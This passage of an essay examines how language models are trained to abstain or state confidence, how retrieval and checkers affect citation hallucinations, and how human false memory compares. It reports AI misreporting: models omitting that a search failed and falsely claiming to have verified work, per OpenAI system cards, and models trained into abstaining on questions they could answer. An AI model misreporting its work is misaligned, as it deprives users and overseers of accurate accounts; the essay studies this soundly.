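| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the formula's prediction. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so abstaining never raises the expected reward there, and neither model abstained. At the highest reward, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers than before training, but also 17 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 71% to 82%.

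Granite stopped answering altogether. Before training, it had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so answering everything scored lower than abstaining from everything. An ideal test-taker would still have answered the questions it was sure of.

### Why models fall silent

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traced this collapse to GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of replies to the same question and strengthens those with above-average rewards for the group. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, abstentions always get above-average rewards, so the model learns to abstain before it has had a chance to find the right answers. Once every reply in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and no reply is strengthened.

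Training a model to say it does not know can make it say so even on questions it can answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with a penalty for errors. They tested it on 500 other easy questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one fell from 1 to below 0.01. When the team forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

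The hard questions had caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from those questions and left everything else the same, the model went on answering. A model doesn't learn a separate policy for each question, so learning to decline hard questions also makes it more likely to decline easy ones. Developers usually add a term to the reward that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades along with the reward signal as the model stops answering. A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, also collapsed and began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

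GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. If a group of eight replies has seven abstentions and one wrong answer, a nine-point penalty has the same effect as a one-point penalty, because GRPO divides the rewards by their spread. A developer who wanted a threshold of 90% would in effect be training the model towards a threshold of 50%.

Che and colleagues chose their mixture so that answering every question would lose points, as it also would on Granite's medical questions. Training on easier questions would not necessarily have the same result. Their results show a risk in one way of applying the threshold formula, which describes what an ideal test-taker should do, not what a model will learn when it is rewarded according to the formula.

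### A reward that adapts to the model

Gao and colleagues avoid the collapse by varying the reward by question. If at least one reply in the group is right, the model loses a point for abstaining or answering wrongly. If none is right, it gains a point for abstaining. In a first stage, half of the training data uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so that the model explores what it can answer before it learns to abstain.

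The next table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentages. They trained the model on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions. The training data did not include BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

| Reward | Natural Questions: right / wrong / abstained | BioASQ: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain if unsure | 39 / 55 / 6 | 56 / 44 / 0 |
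| Right or wrong | 56 / 44 / 0 | 66 / 34 / 0 |
| Fixed reward for abstaining | 35 / 12 / 54 | 39 / 4 / 57 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 58 / 10 / 33 |

Gao and colleagues say that their method, KARL, reduces hallucination without sacrificing accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. But the model given right-or-wrong training answered 56% of the Natural Questions correctly, and the KARL model answered only 43% correctly. KARL gave up about 14 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 27 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, that trade improves the score only when a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

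The reward is also cruder than the threshold formula. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a group of eight replies will contain at least one right answer 83% of the time, so the model is usually penalised for abstaining on a question it would probably get wrong. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, uses a finer reward. It estimates the chance of success for each question in advance and rewards abstaining more when that chance is low. It also adjusts this reward during training if the model starts to abstain too often or too rarely.

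### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer every question and state its confidence *q*, a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

- 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right
- −*q*² if the answer is wrong

The squared terms come from the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced for forecasts in 1950. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if right and loses 0.81 if wrong. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward reaches its maximum of *p*² when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns an average of 0.36, while claiming certainty earns 0.20.

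Without the point for a correct answer, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it. Damani and colleagues see this risk in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration.

They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They also tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

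| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the new reward removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, right-or-wrong training made calibration worse than no training, while the new reward roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. On those datasets, the model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question on different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

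Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues kept the right-or-wrong training and only asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

The AUROC results are weaker. After the new training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, so it would rank nearly a third of pairs of right and wrong answers the wrong way round. The model had learnt to estimate how often it is right much better than it had learnt to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With right-or-wrong training, the stated confidence was no better than chance, at 0.50, but the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer scored 0.72. On this task, then, the ordinary model already had the useful information, and the new reward mainly got a model to report it. On the other datasets,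 stated confidence after the new training did somewhat better than those probabilities, 0.68 against 0.60, so the training may also have added some information.

Che and colleagues recommend this approach over rewarding abstention. A model that must always answer can't stop answering during training, and the developer can set the threshold afterwards to suit the product. After confidence training, their 7-billion-weight model answered 98% of the questions in one test, with 94% accuracy. That was a single run, and they used a probe to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that the model could have expressed its confidence in words. Later work still builds on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

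### What caution costs

Every method that made models abstain more also made them withhold some right answers. Even a plain instruction can do this. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) told GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Their false answers fell from 30% and 38% of the questions to zero, but each also refused one of the ten questions it could have answered. The test had only 50 questions and the models are now old, so the share of right answers lost this way is very uncertain.

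*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models taught by example to abstain struggle to do so in new domains, and that further fine-tuning can weaken the ability. Gao and colleagues' results on biomedical questions are more encouraging, perhaps because their model learnt from the outcomes of its own attempts.

Calibration also adds no knowledge. Even when GPT-5-mini guessed at nearly everything, it got only 22% of the SimpleQA questions right. With perfect calibration, it would tell users that it didn't know the answers to most of the rest. That is much better than making something up, but users would still have to look elsewhere for the answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, so models will always need to abstain sometimes.

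### Capacity or imitation

A critic can reply that a model trained to say "I don't know" has learnt the phrase without learning to recognise what it doesn't know. One way to check is to test whether its abstentions do better than skipping questions at random. Gemini 4 Carbon's did on AA-Omniscience.

Granite, one of the models Jha and colleagues trained, fails this check. At first it hardly ever abstained on open-ended mathematics problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. To fix this, they first fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Such examples teach the phrase without connecting it to which problems the model can solve. After reinforcement learning, Granite got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Jha and colleagues compare this with the untrained model, which got 54%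 wrong. But a version trained with reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong. If that version had skipped 39% of the problems at random, it would have got about 40% right and 21% wrong, which is better on both counts. The test was small and the fine-tuning may have damaged Granite's mathematics, but these results give no evidence that it abstained mainly on problems it would otherwise have got wrong.

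KARL passes easily. On the biomedical questions, Llama got 86% of the ones it attempted right, while the version that answered everything got 66% right. GPT-5-mini's choices on SimpleQA also pass. But like Gemini, these models could be relying on how obscure a question looks.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that four models' confidence predicted when they would abstain, and that their stated confidence and the confidence derived from their probabilities each added information that the other lacked. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), training on a single unanswerable problem, about a payphone call whose initial rate was missing, made a model abstain more on other unanswerable problems. Training on the same problem with the missing sentence restored did not produce this gain. One example can hardly teach a model what makes problems unanswerable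 in general, so it probably prompted the model to use a distinction it could already draw. But this result supports the capacity in premise 2 only indirectly, because the missing sentence was detectable from the question itself, unlike a fact the model doesn't know.

Other evidence, however, suggests that models do not use their confidence well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that the confidence a model reports is a better guide to whether it will stick to an answer than to whether the answer is right. Training has also had little success in teaching models to follow a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning left models insensitive to a threshold stated in the question. In another experiment, a single model responded only weakly to different penalties, while separate models,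 each trained for one penalty, did better. So far, training seems to teach models a fixed level of caution more easily than it teaches them when to vary it.

I think the abstentions of GPT-5-mini and KARL show a real but rough capacity, because they track what the model is likely to get wrong and carry over to new subjects. If training created this capacity, premise 4 is false as far as training is concerned. If training only brought out something the model already had, as the HotpotQA probabilities and the payphone experiment suggest, premise 2 was false before the training began. The critic can still argue that the capacity is too unreliable for general intelligence, but would then be disputing how much of it is required while accepting that models have some.

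## Looking facts up and checking answers

Premise 4 also covers retrieval, which works very well for short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 49% of SimpleQA right without search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% right with web search. SimpleQA has an estimated error rate of about 3%, so there is little room left for improvement.

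A correct answer copied from a web page doesn't show that the model can distinguish true statements from fabricated ones. The model may have fabricated less only because the page supplied the answer.

### From a question to a citation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which three models got wrong from memory. The model can answer directly or search the web. If it searches, it writes a query such as "Adam Kalai PhD thesis title", and a search engine returns a list of pages. The software around the model opens some of them, picks out the passages that best match the question, and adds them to the model's input. The model still predicts one word after another, but a passage containing the right title makes that title far more probable than any other. The model then attaches a link to the page.

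| Step | What can go wrong | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model answers from memory instead | A wrong title with no source |
| Searching | Nothing relevant turns up, or the search tool is down | An admission, or an invented title |
| Choosing a page | The page is wrong or describes someone else | A wrong title with a real source |
| Reading | The model ignores the page and uses its memory | A wrong title and a link that contradicts it |
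| Writing | The model adds a detail that the page doesn't contain | The right title with an unsupported detail |

If a page the model looks up gives the wrong title and the model repeats it accurately, the model hasn't invented anything. Fan and colleagues don't count such errors as hallucinations.

If premise 2 is true, a model can't detect gaps in its knowledge, so it has no basis for deciding when to search. Fan and colleagues tested this ability with 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and research papers and others asking the same things about ones that don't exist. Models tended to abstain on the nonexistent items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. The team suggests that an obscure title leaves some trace in the training text, which encourages a guess, while a fabricated title leaves none. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy fits this pattern. A model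 that searches only when a subject looks unfamiliar would therefore skip some of the searches it most needs. Developers can avoid this by making the product search every time, but searching takes time and money.

A model's answer should disclose when a search has failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require search, but the search tool doesn't work. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message omits this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. We can't work out either model's rate from this ratio, but Astra's can't be above 10%, because Sol's can't be above 100%.

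A search can also return a document that lacks the answer. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested this with 204 questions about very long texts, in which the model had to avoid making up evidence for a figure missing from the target document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. GPT-5.5's result is surprising because on AA-Omniscience it answered nearly every question, whether or not it could answer correctly. It seems to detect missing information much more reliably in a document than in its own memory, or at least to act on it more reliably. That makes some sense, since the model can read the whole document but has no list of what its weights contain.

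### How HalluHard works

HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests models on long answers that cite sources. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assault. The model has to decide whether the court can admit a witness's testimony that, the night before the alleged crime, the mechanic said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.

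Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims in all three replies.

A judging system then takes individual claims from each reply and searches the web for the cited sources. It opens web pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and passes them to GPT-5-mini, which decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists, but it requires the test's answers to stay the same over time.

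To limit costs, the team used only 100 questions from each of the three citation-based subjects and checked up to five claims per reply. The hallucination rate for these subjects is the share of checked claims that failed. For programming, where models seldom cite sources, the rate is the share of replies with at least one made-up package, function or installation command.

### What web search changed

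The table gives the hallucination rates for the two models that the team tested both with and without search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
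| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate, and the gains in research and medicine were large. But a 30% failure rate is still very high for claims with citations.

On the research questions, search removed most of the references that were invented or misdescribed, and the models' main remaining error was to cite a real source for something it doesn't say. With search, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with an invented or misdescribed source fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, the first share fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and the second from 83.9% to 29.5%.

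Fan and colleagues' explanation is that a paper's title appears in many places online, but its details usually appear only in the full text, which is often a PDF. The models could find links to these PDFs but couldn't open them, so they often cited papers they hadn't read. Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably accounts for much of the gap between them. If this explanation is right, some of the failures come from a limitation of the search tool, and developers could reduce them by letting the models open the files. That doesn't excuse the models, because a researcher who had seen only a paper's abstract could still stick to what the abstract says.

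Errors can also spread through a conversation. In the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later replies, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared in later ones. A wrong reference becomes part of the text the model reads before its next reply, and nothing in that text marks it as less reliable than a document from a search.

### Why some rates are near 1%

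OpenAI has reported hallucination rates of about 1% for gpt-5-thinking with browsing, on three tests of long factual answers. One reason these rates differ from HalluHard's is the subject matter. The questions in tests such as LongFact, one of OpenAI's three, are about topics that many websites cover, whereas half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations.

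HalluHard also defines hallucination more broadly, counting a true statement with the wrong footnote as one. Claude's 30% rate therefore overstates the share of its claims that were false, though the benchmark doesn't measure by how much. The judge checks only claims with citations, so a reply's other statements don't affect the rate.

The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims by hand. They agreed on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. The judge is accurate enough for showing that search helps, but not for ranking models whose scores differ by only a few points.

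Both models in the table are about a year old. GPT-6 Astra's very low rate on Harvey LAB-AA suggests that newer models misreport documents much less often, though that test gives the model the right documents from the start.

### Invented court cases

Invented citations have done the most visible damage in case law, with 1,598 court cases involving them on record by June 2026. In principle, retrieval should solve this problem, since software can look up whether a court decision exists.

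The results on HalluHard's legal questions are less encouraging. Of these questions, 200 come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues, and the rest are adapted from past bar exams. Search lowered Claude's rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose by two points, which is small enough to be chance. Search may have helped less here because many of the questions depend on well-known legal rules. Without search, models already did better on them than on the research or medical questions, so search had less room to improve their answers.

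Search may also make legal errors harder to notice. A judge or opposing lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real decision to find out that it doesn't support the argument. If models start citing real cases for the wrong points, as they did with research papers, the number of invented cases in court could fall while lawyers keep submitting misleading briefs.

### Checking by a second pass

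A developer can have something check the model's answer, with or without giving the model better material. The same model can reread its draft or answer the question again, as in the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues. A different model can judge the answer, or a program can look up each reference.

Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, of which 20 are false. A checker catches 90% of the false claims but also rejects 10% of the true ones. After one check, 2 false claims remain and 8 true ones have been lost. A second checker with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave an average of 0.2 false claims, but the total number of true claims lost would rise to about 15. If the second checker misses the same false claims as the first, 2 still remain.

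A second check helps less when both checkers make the same mistakes. A model that checks its own answers often repeats its mistakes. Many of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* came up on all six attempts, so asking again would not have corrected them. The SimpleQA check also let through 14 of GPT-5's wrong answers per 100 questions. Different models could share mistakes too, because they learn from much of the same web text and may read the same unreliable page.

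It is hard to say how often different models do this. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries by ten models from eight families and had human experts mark the hallucinations in them. It chose summaries on which popular hallucination detectors, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, disagreed. When two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the collection is a good source of hard cases and shows that detectors don't make all the same mistakes. But this method leaves out any summary on which every detector gave the same wrong verdict, and in those cases a second opinion would be useless.

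Giving the checker new information helps more reliably than adding another opinion. HalluHard's judge reads the cited source in full, while an older method called SAFE reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays. On the claims that the postgraduates checked, SAFE's verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched theirs 81.8% of the time, six points less than those of HalluHard's judge. With so few claims, the gap is only seven or eight verdicts, but it is in the expected direction. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from Vectara, instead gives its judge, FaithJudge, examples of hallucinations that people have already marked. Vectara says this makes the judge's verdicts substantially better.

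Reasoning before answering also lets a model check itself. On HalluHard's legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little and 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer answers when they reason more, and each extra claim may be wrong.

A model may also report a check that it never made. OpenAI measured how often its models gave misleading accounts of their work on programming tasks, including false claims to have verified something. GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The company chose tasks likely to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Still, users can't rely on a model's claim to have checked an answer without evidence from outside the model, such as a record of the search or the result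 of running the code.

### Do tools count?

If a model with search and a good checker rarely states falsehoods, a critic can still object that the model itself is no better than before. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, make a version of this argument in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated person, and test for it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. One of these abilities is memory, which a model must show without external tools. In one question, they ask for the key strategy that Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. The right response is that he never fought there. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any credit for avoiding hallucinations.

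"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "capability contortion" for relying on a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another, which can make a system look more general than it is. Retrieval is one of its main examples. The paper argues that retrieval hides a model's inability to recall reliably what it learnt in training and, more seriously, its lack of any lasting memory of its own experience. It compares intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, so a test that lets one part cover for another would miss the defect.

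An obvious objection is that people look facts up too. We don't usually think a doctor who looks up a dose is faking competence. Well-educated adults use notes, libraries and search engines, and knowing how to use them is part of being well educated.

Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that psychologists also take away people's notes when they test memory, to find out what a person's memory can do. That is a good reason to test a model without search, but not to conclude that a system with search lacks general intelligence, because a system can have a weak part and still do everything the definition requires.

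It is also unclear what counts as a contortion. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is using its skill with language to make up for its weakness at reasoning without writing. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that can reason in this way. They might reply that reasoning adds no information from outside the model, whereas search does. But that can't be the whole distinction, because they also count it as a contortion when developers use a model's own ability to read very long texts in place of long-term memory.

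### Two forgetful historians

Suppose that two historians, Ruth and Edwin, both have terrible memories, but their books are equally accurate. Ruth knows her memory is bad, so she looks up every date and quotation before she uses it, and leaves a gap in her manuscript if the archive has no answer. Edwin never notices when his memory fails him and would readily make up a date, but his assistant checks every sentence against the archive and crosses out whatever it doesn't support.

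Few people would deny that Ruth is generally intelligent, which is a problem for any definition that requires someone to know the facts from memory. If Hendrycks and colleagues tested her general knowledge without her books, she would do badly, and we would learn very little from her score about how good a historian she is.

But if the archive were closed and someone asked both historians about Napoleon's South African campaign, Ruth would say she'd have to check, and Edwin would make up an account of it. No one could have seen this difference in their books. So a test without tools is useful for assessing premise 2, as long as it scores invention separately from ignorance, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

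Current models resemble Ruth in some ways and Edwin in others. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on a Google test of facts from memory and 73.2% on one with search, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The tests have different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of search exactly, but either historian would show a similar gap. GPT-5.5 behaves like Edwin when it answers from memory and more like Ruth when it has a document to work from. On HalluHard, models with search resembled an Edwin whose assistant checks that each cited book exists but doesn't always open it.

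The comparison with historians doesn't answer the complaint about lasting memory. Next week, Ruth will still remember roughly what she read today and which shelf it came from. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage of new information, so each new conversation starts from scratch unless software supplies notes from earlier ones. This may be a better reason than hallucination to deny that a model is generally intelligent. But it concerns learning, and a system that forgot everything overnight could still avoid overstating what it knew each day.

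### The model and the whole system

Premise 4 is largely right about retrieval if we consider the model alone. Documents supply facts but don't change the model's ability to monitor its own memory, so GPT-5.5 would go back to guessing without the search tool. Retrieval does show that a model can be much better at judging what a text supports than at judging what it remembers, and a checker can use that ability.

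Premise 4 is much weaker when applied to the whole system. Edwin can't tell a real date from an invented one, but he and his assistant can together. Similarly, a product that looks up every case, reads the decision and removes any claim the decision doesn't support would have the ability that the critics say is missing. HalluHard suggests that products were still well short of this at the start of 2026, mainly because they were more reliable at confirming that sources existed than at reporting what they said.

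A critic can say that such a product is no longer just a language model. That would save premise 4, but it would limit the conclusion to models that work from memory alone, which is not how most people now use them. Marcus would also have less to object to, because a model that must find its facts in an archive and pass an independent check is at least a step towards the kind of system he wants.

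## How human misremembering and overconfidence compare

Edwin, the historian who never notices when his memory fails him, is less unusual than he sounds. Psychologists can get most healthy adults to remember something that never happened, and many of those adults feel sure of it. This bears on premise 3, that general intelligence requires being able to tell truth from invention. Marcus accepts that people misremember but argues that their errors and a model's have different causes. Error rates alone aren't enough to answer him, so we also need to know whether people notice their errors, what they make up, and how they react when corrected.

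### The word that wasn't on the list

In 1959, the psychologist James Deese wrote lists of words that people associate with a target word he left out. One list began with table, sit, legs and seat, but didn't include "chair". Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read six lists of this kind aloud to 36 students. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered. The researchers told them to be reasonably confident of each word and not to guess.

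The students recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. All other wrong words together turned up on only 14% of the lists, so the students weren't guessing wildly. A few minutes after the last list, they took a recognition test and rated how sure they were of each word.

| Word on the test | Judged to be from a list | Judged to be from a list, and "sure" |
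|---|---|---|
| From a list | 86% | 75% |
| The missing word | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related, not on a list | 21% | Close to 0% |
| Unrelated, not on a list | 2% | Close to 0% |

The students could easily tell real words from unrelated ones but could hardly tell real words from the missing word. Their confidence helped a little, since they were sure of real words more often than of the missing word. When students wrote down the missing word, it was among the last fifth of their words 63% of the time and among the first fifth only 2% of the time.

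In a second experiment, which used more and longer lists, false recall rose to 55%. Neither figure measures how often people misremember in everyday life. For the first experiment, Roediger and McDermott picked lists that had misled Deese's subjects especially often, much as AA-Omniscience's developers picked questions that models found hard.

The pattern resembles Cheang and colleagues' example of a model that says Obama was born in Chicago. In both cases, the error is closely associated with the truth, and confidence is of little help in detecting it.

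Researchers have also given the word lists to language models. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that larger models almost never falsely recognised the missing words, whereas people do so about 70% of the time with the same lists. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its models accepted 11% of the missing words and 5% of new words overall. The paper calls this highly consistent with the human effect, although the effect is far weaker in the models.

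These comparisons favour the models, which can check each word against the list because it is part of the text they read before answering. A student with the list on the desk would also do very well. A fair test would use something the models had learnt in pretraining and couldn't reread.

*The Price of Meaning* (2026) makes a similar point about the lack of an external record in human memory. It also reports running the test on a vector database, a search index that stores texts with similar meanings close together. With the cut-off set so that the index rejected every unrelated word, it still accepted 58% of the missing words. People accept about 55%, by the paper's estimate. The paper concludes that any memory organised by meaning will make such errors. That may be true, but the result is also a good reason not to infer a shared mechanism from a similar error rate, because many of the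 students were sure they had heard the missing words and the index has no sense of having heard anything.

### Events and choices that never happened

People can falsely remember whole events as well as single words. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults a booklet describing four events from their childhood. Relatives had supplied three of the events, and Loftus and Pickrell had made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five. Seven of the 24 said they remembered this event fully or partly, and six still did in later interviews.

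In 2023, Gillian Murphy and colleagues published a repeat of the study with 123 people, 35% of whom they classed as having a false memory of getting lost. These figures include partial memories, and critics have questioned whether some participants were remembering a real occasion. *Similarity between false memory (of humans) and hallucination( of LLMs)*, a post on the blog Science Surf, quotes a summary of another experiment, in which Calado and colleagues told adults that they had lost a cuddly toy several times as children. They found that the adults formed this false memory as easily as one of losing the toy once.

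Most people in the shopping mall studies resisted the suggestion, and those who accepted it had been told that the story came from their own family. The closest equivalent for a model is a question with a false premise, such as the one about Napoleon's South African campaign. But the studies explain only how people come to accept someone else's invention, and models also invent dissertations and court cases that nobody suggested.

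People can invent reasons without much prompting. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps. On many of the others, they readily explained a choice they had never made, sometimes citing details found only in the rejected photograph. One participant mentioned liking earrings, though the woman they had picked wore none.

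This is probably the closest human parallel to Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it had added 36 and 59. Both explanations were plausible, but neither described what had led to the answer. They may still have arisen in very different ways. The participants were looking at a photograph and searching for something to like in it, while Claude was producing a kind of explanation that was common in its training text.

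### Vivid memories that don't fade

For *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories* (2003), Talarico and Rubin asked 54 Duke University students on 12 September 2001 how they had heard about the previous day's terrorist attacks. The students also described an ordinary event from the days before, such as a party. A third of them answered the same questions again after one week, a third after six weeks and the rest after 32 weeks.

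Two raters compared the accounts detail by detail. If a student first wrote that Mike was there and later that Sue was, the raters counted an inconsistency. Memories of the attacks were no more consistent than memories of parties. Over time, both contained fewer consistent details and more inconsistent ones.

The students' memories of ordinary events became less vivid over time, and the students rightly became less confident in them. But their memories of hearing about the attacks stayed vivid, and they remained confident in those. Students who had reacted more strongly at the start, with a pounding heart or a knotted stomach, were later more confident in their memories of hearing the news, but their accounts were no more consistent.

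People can repeat the same mistake, so consistent accounts aren't always accurate, but if two accounts contradict each other, at least one is wrong. A longer study tracked people's memories of the same attacks for ten years. Participants forgot quickly in the first year and much more slowly after that, but their confidence stayed high throughout.

These results count against the view that people have a general ability to sense when a memory is false. The students had a useful signal of accuracy for their memories of ordinary events. For their memories of hearing about the attacks, that signal was no longer a reliable guide to accuracy, and they could not tell this from the experience of remembering.

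### How sure people are of facts

Hallucinations are more often about public facts than about someone's own past, so research on general knowledge is a closer comparison. Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed calibration research up to 1980. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers and say how likely they are to be right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. When they say 100%, they are often right only about 80% of the time.

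Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people's overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and that people are underconfident about easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) consider a statistical explanation the simplest. Vanity is another possible explanation.

Suppose someone's confidence stays near 75% because they can't tell very well how hard a question is. If they get 90% of an easy set right, they are underconfident by 15 points. If they get 55% of a hard set right, they are overconfident by 20 points. Any person or system that judges difficulty poorly will show the same effect, so finding it in a model doesn't mean that the model has humanlike pride or doubt.

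### Korsakoff's syndrome

Healthy people usually have thousands of accurate memories to check a false one against, but some people with Korsakoff's syndrome do not. In this syndrome, a severe lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking, damages parts of the brain needed to form new memories. Patients may forget a conversation within minutes. Some also confabulate, especially early in the illness. For example, a patient who has been in hospital for a month might say that he went to work yesterday, describe what he did there, and believe it. Such stories often contain real memories placed at the wrong time.

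The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff, who in the 1880s described the syndrome now named after him, was struck by how much his patients could still do. They drew correct conclusions from what they were told, made jokes and played chess or cards, and a visitor might not notice at first that anything was wrong. Later testing partly supports him. Many patients score near the average on standard intelligence tests but at least 20 points lower on comparable memory tests.

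Intelligence is only partly preserved in these patients. Many have trouble planning or dropping a rule that has stopped working. Intelligence tests also rely heavily on vocabulary and other things learnt long ago, which the disease tends to spare. Not every patient confabulates, and in some who do, the confabulation fades while the memory loss remains, so a group's average score can't be taken as the score of patients who were confabulating when they took the test.

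In 1987, the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished two forms of confabulation. Patients with the spontaneous form volunteer false stories and may act on them, and they often also have frontal lobe damage. The provoked form consists of errors patients make when their memory is tested. Kopelman found that healthy people made similar errors when recalling a story a week later. At least some confabulation therefore seems to be a normal result of weak memory.

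Patients who confabulate but can still follow an argument and win at chess are the hardest human case for the view that confabulating rules out general intelligence, since anyone who holds that view would have to deny that these patients are generally intelligent. A critic can reply that we call the condition a disorder because something important is missing, and that many of these patients can't live without help. That is true, but they can still reason about many subjects despite their serious impairment.

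Models also resemble confabulating patients less than the shared word "confabulation" suggests. The patient had a functioning memory for decades and then lost part of it. GPT-5.5 makes up obscure facts but can keep track of a long document it is given, which many of these patients could not do.

### The same questions for people and models

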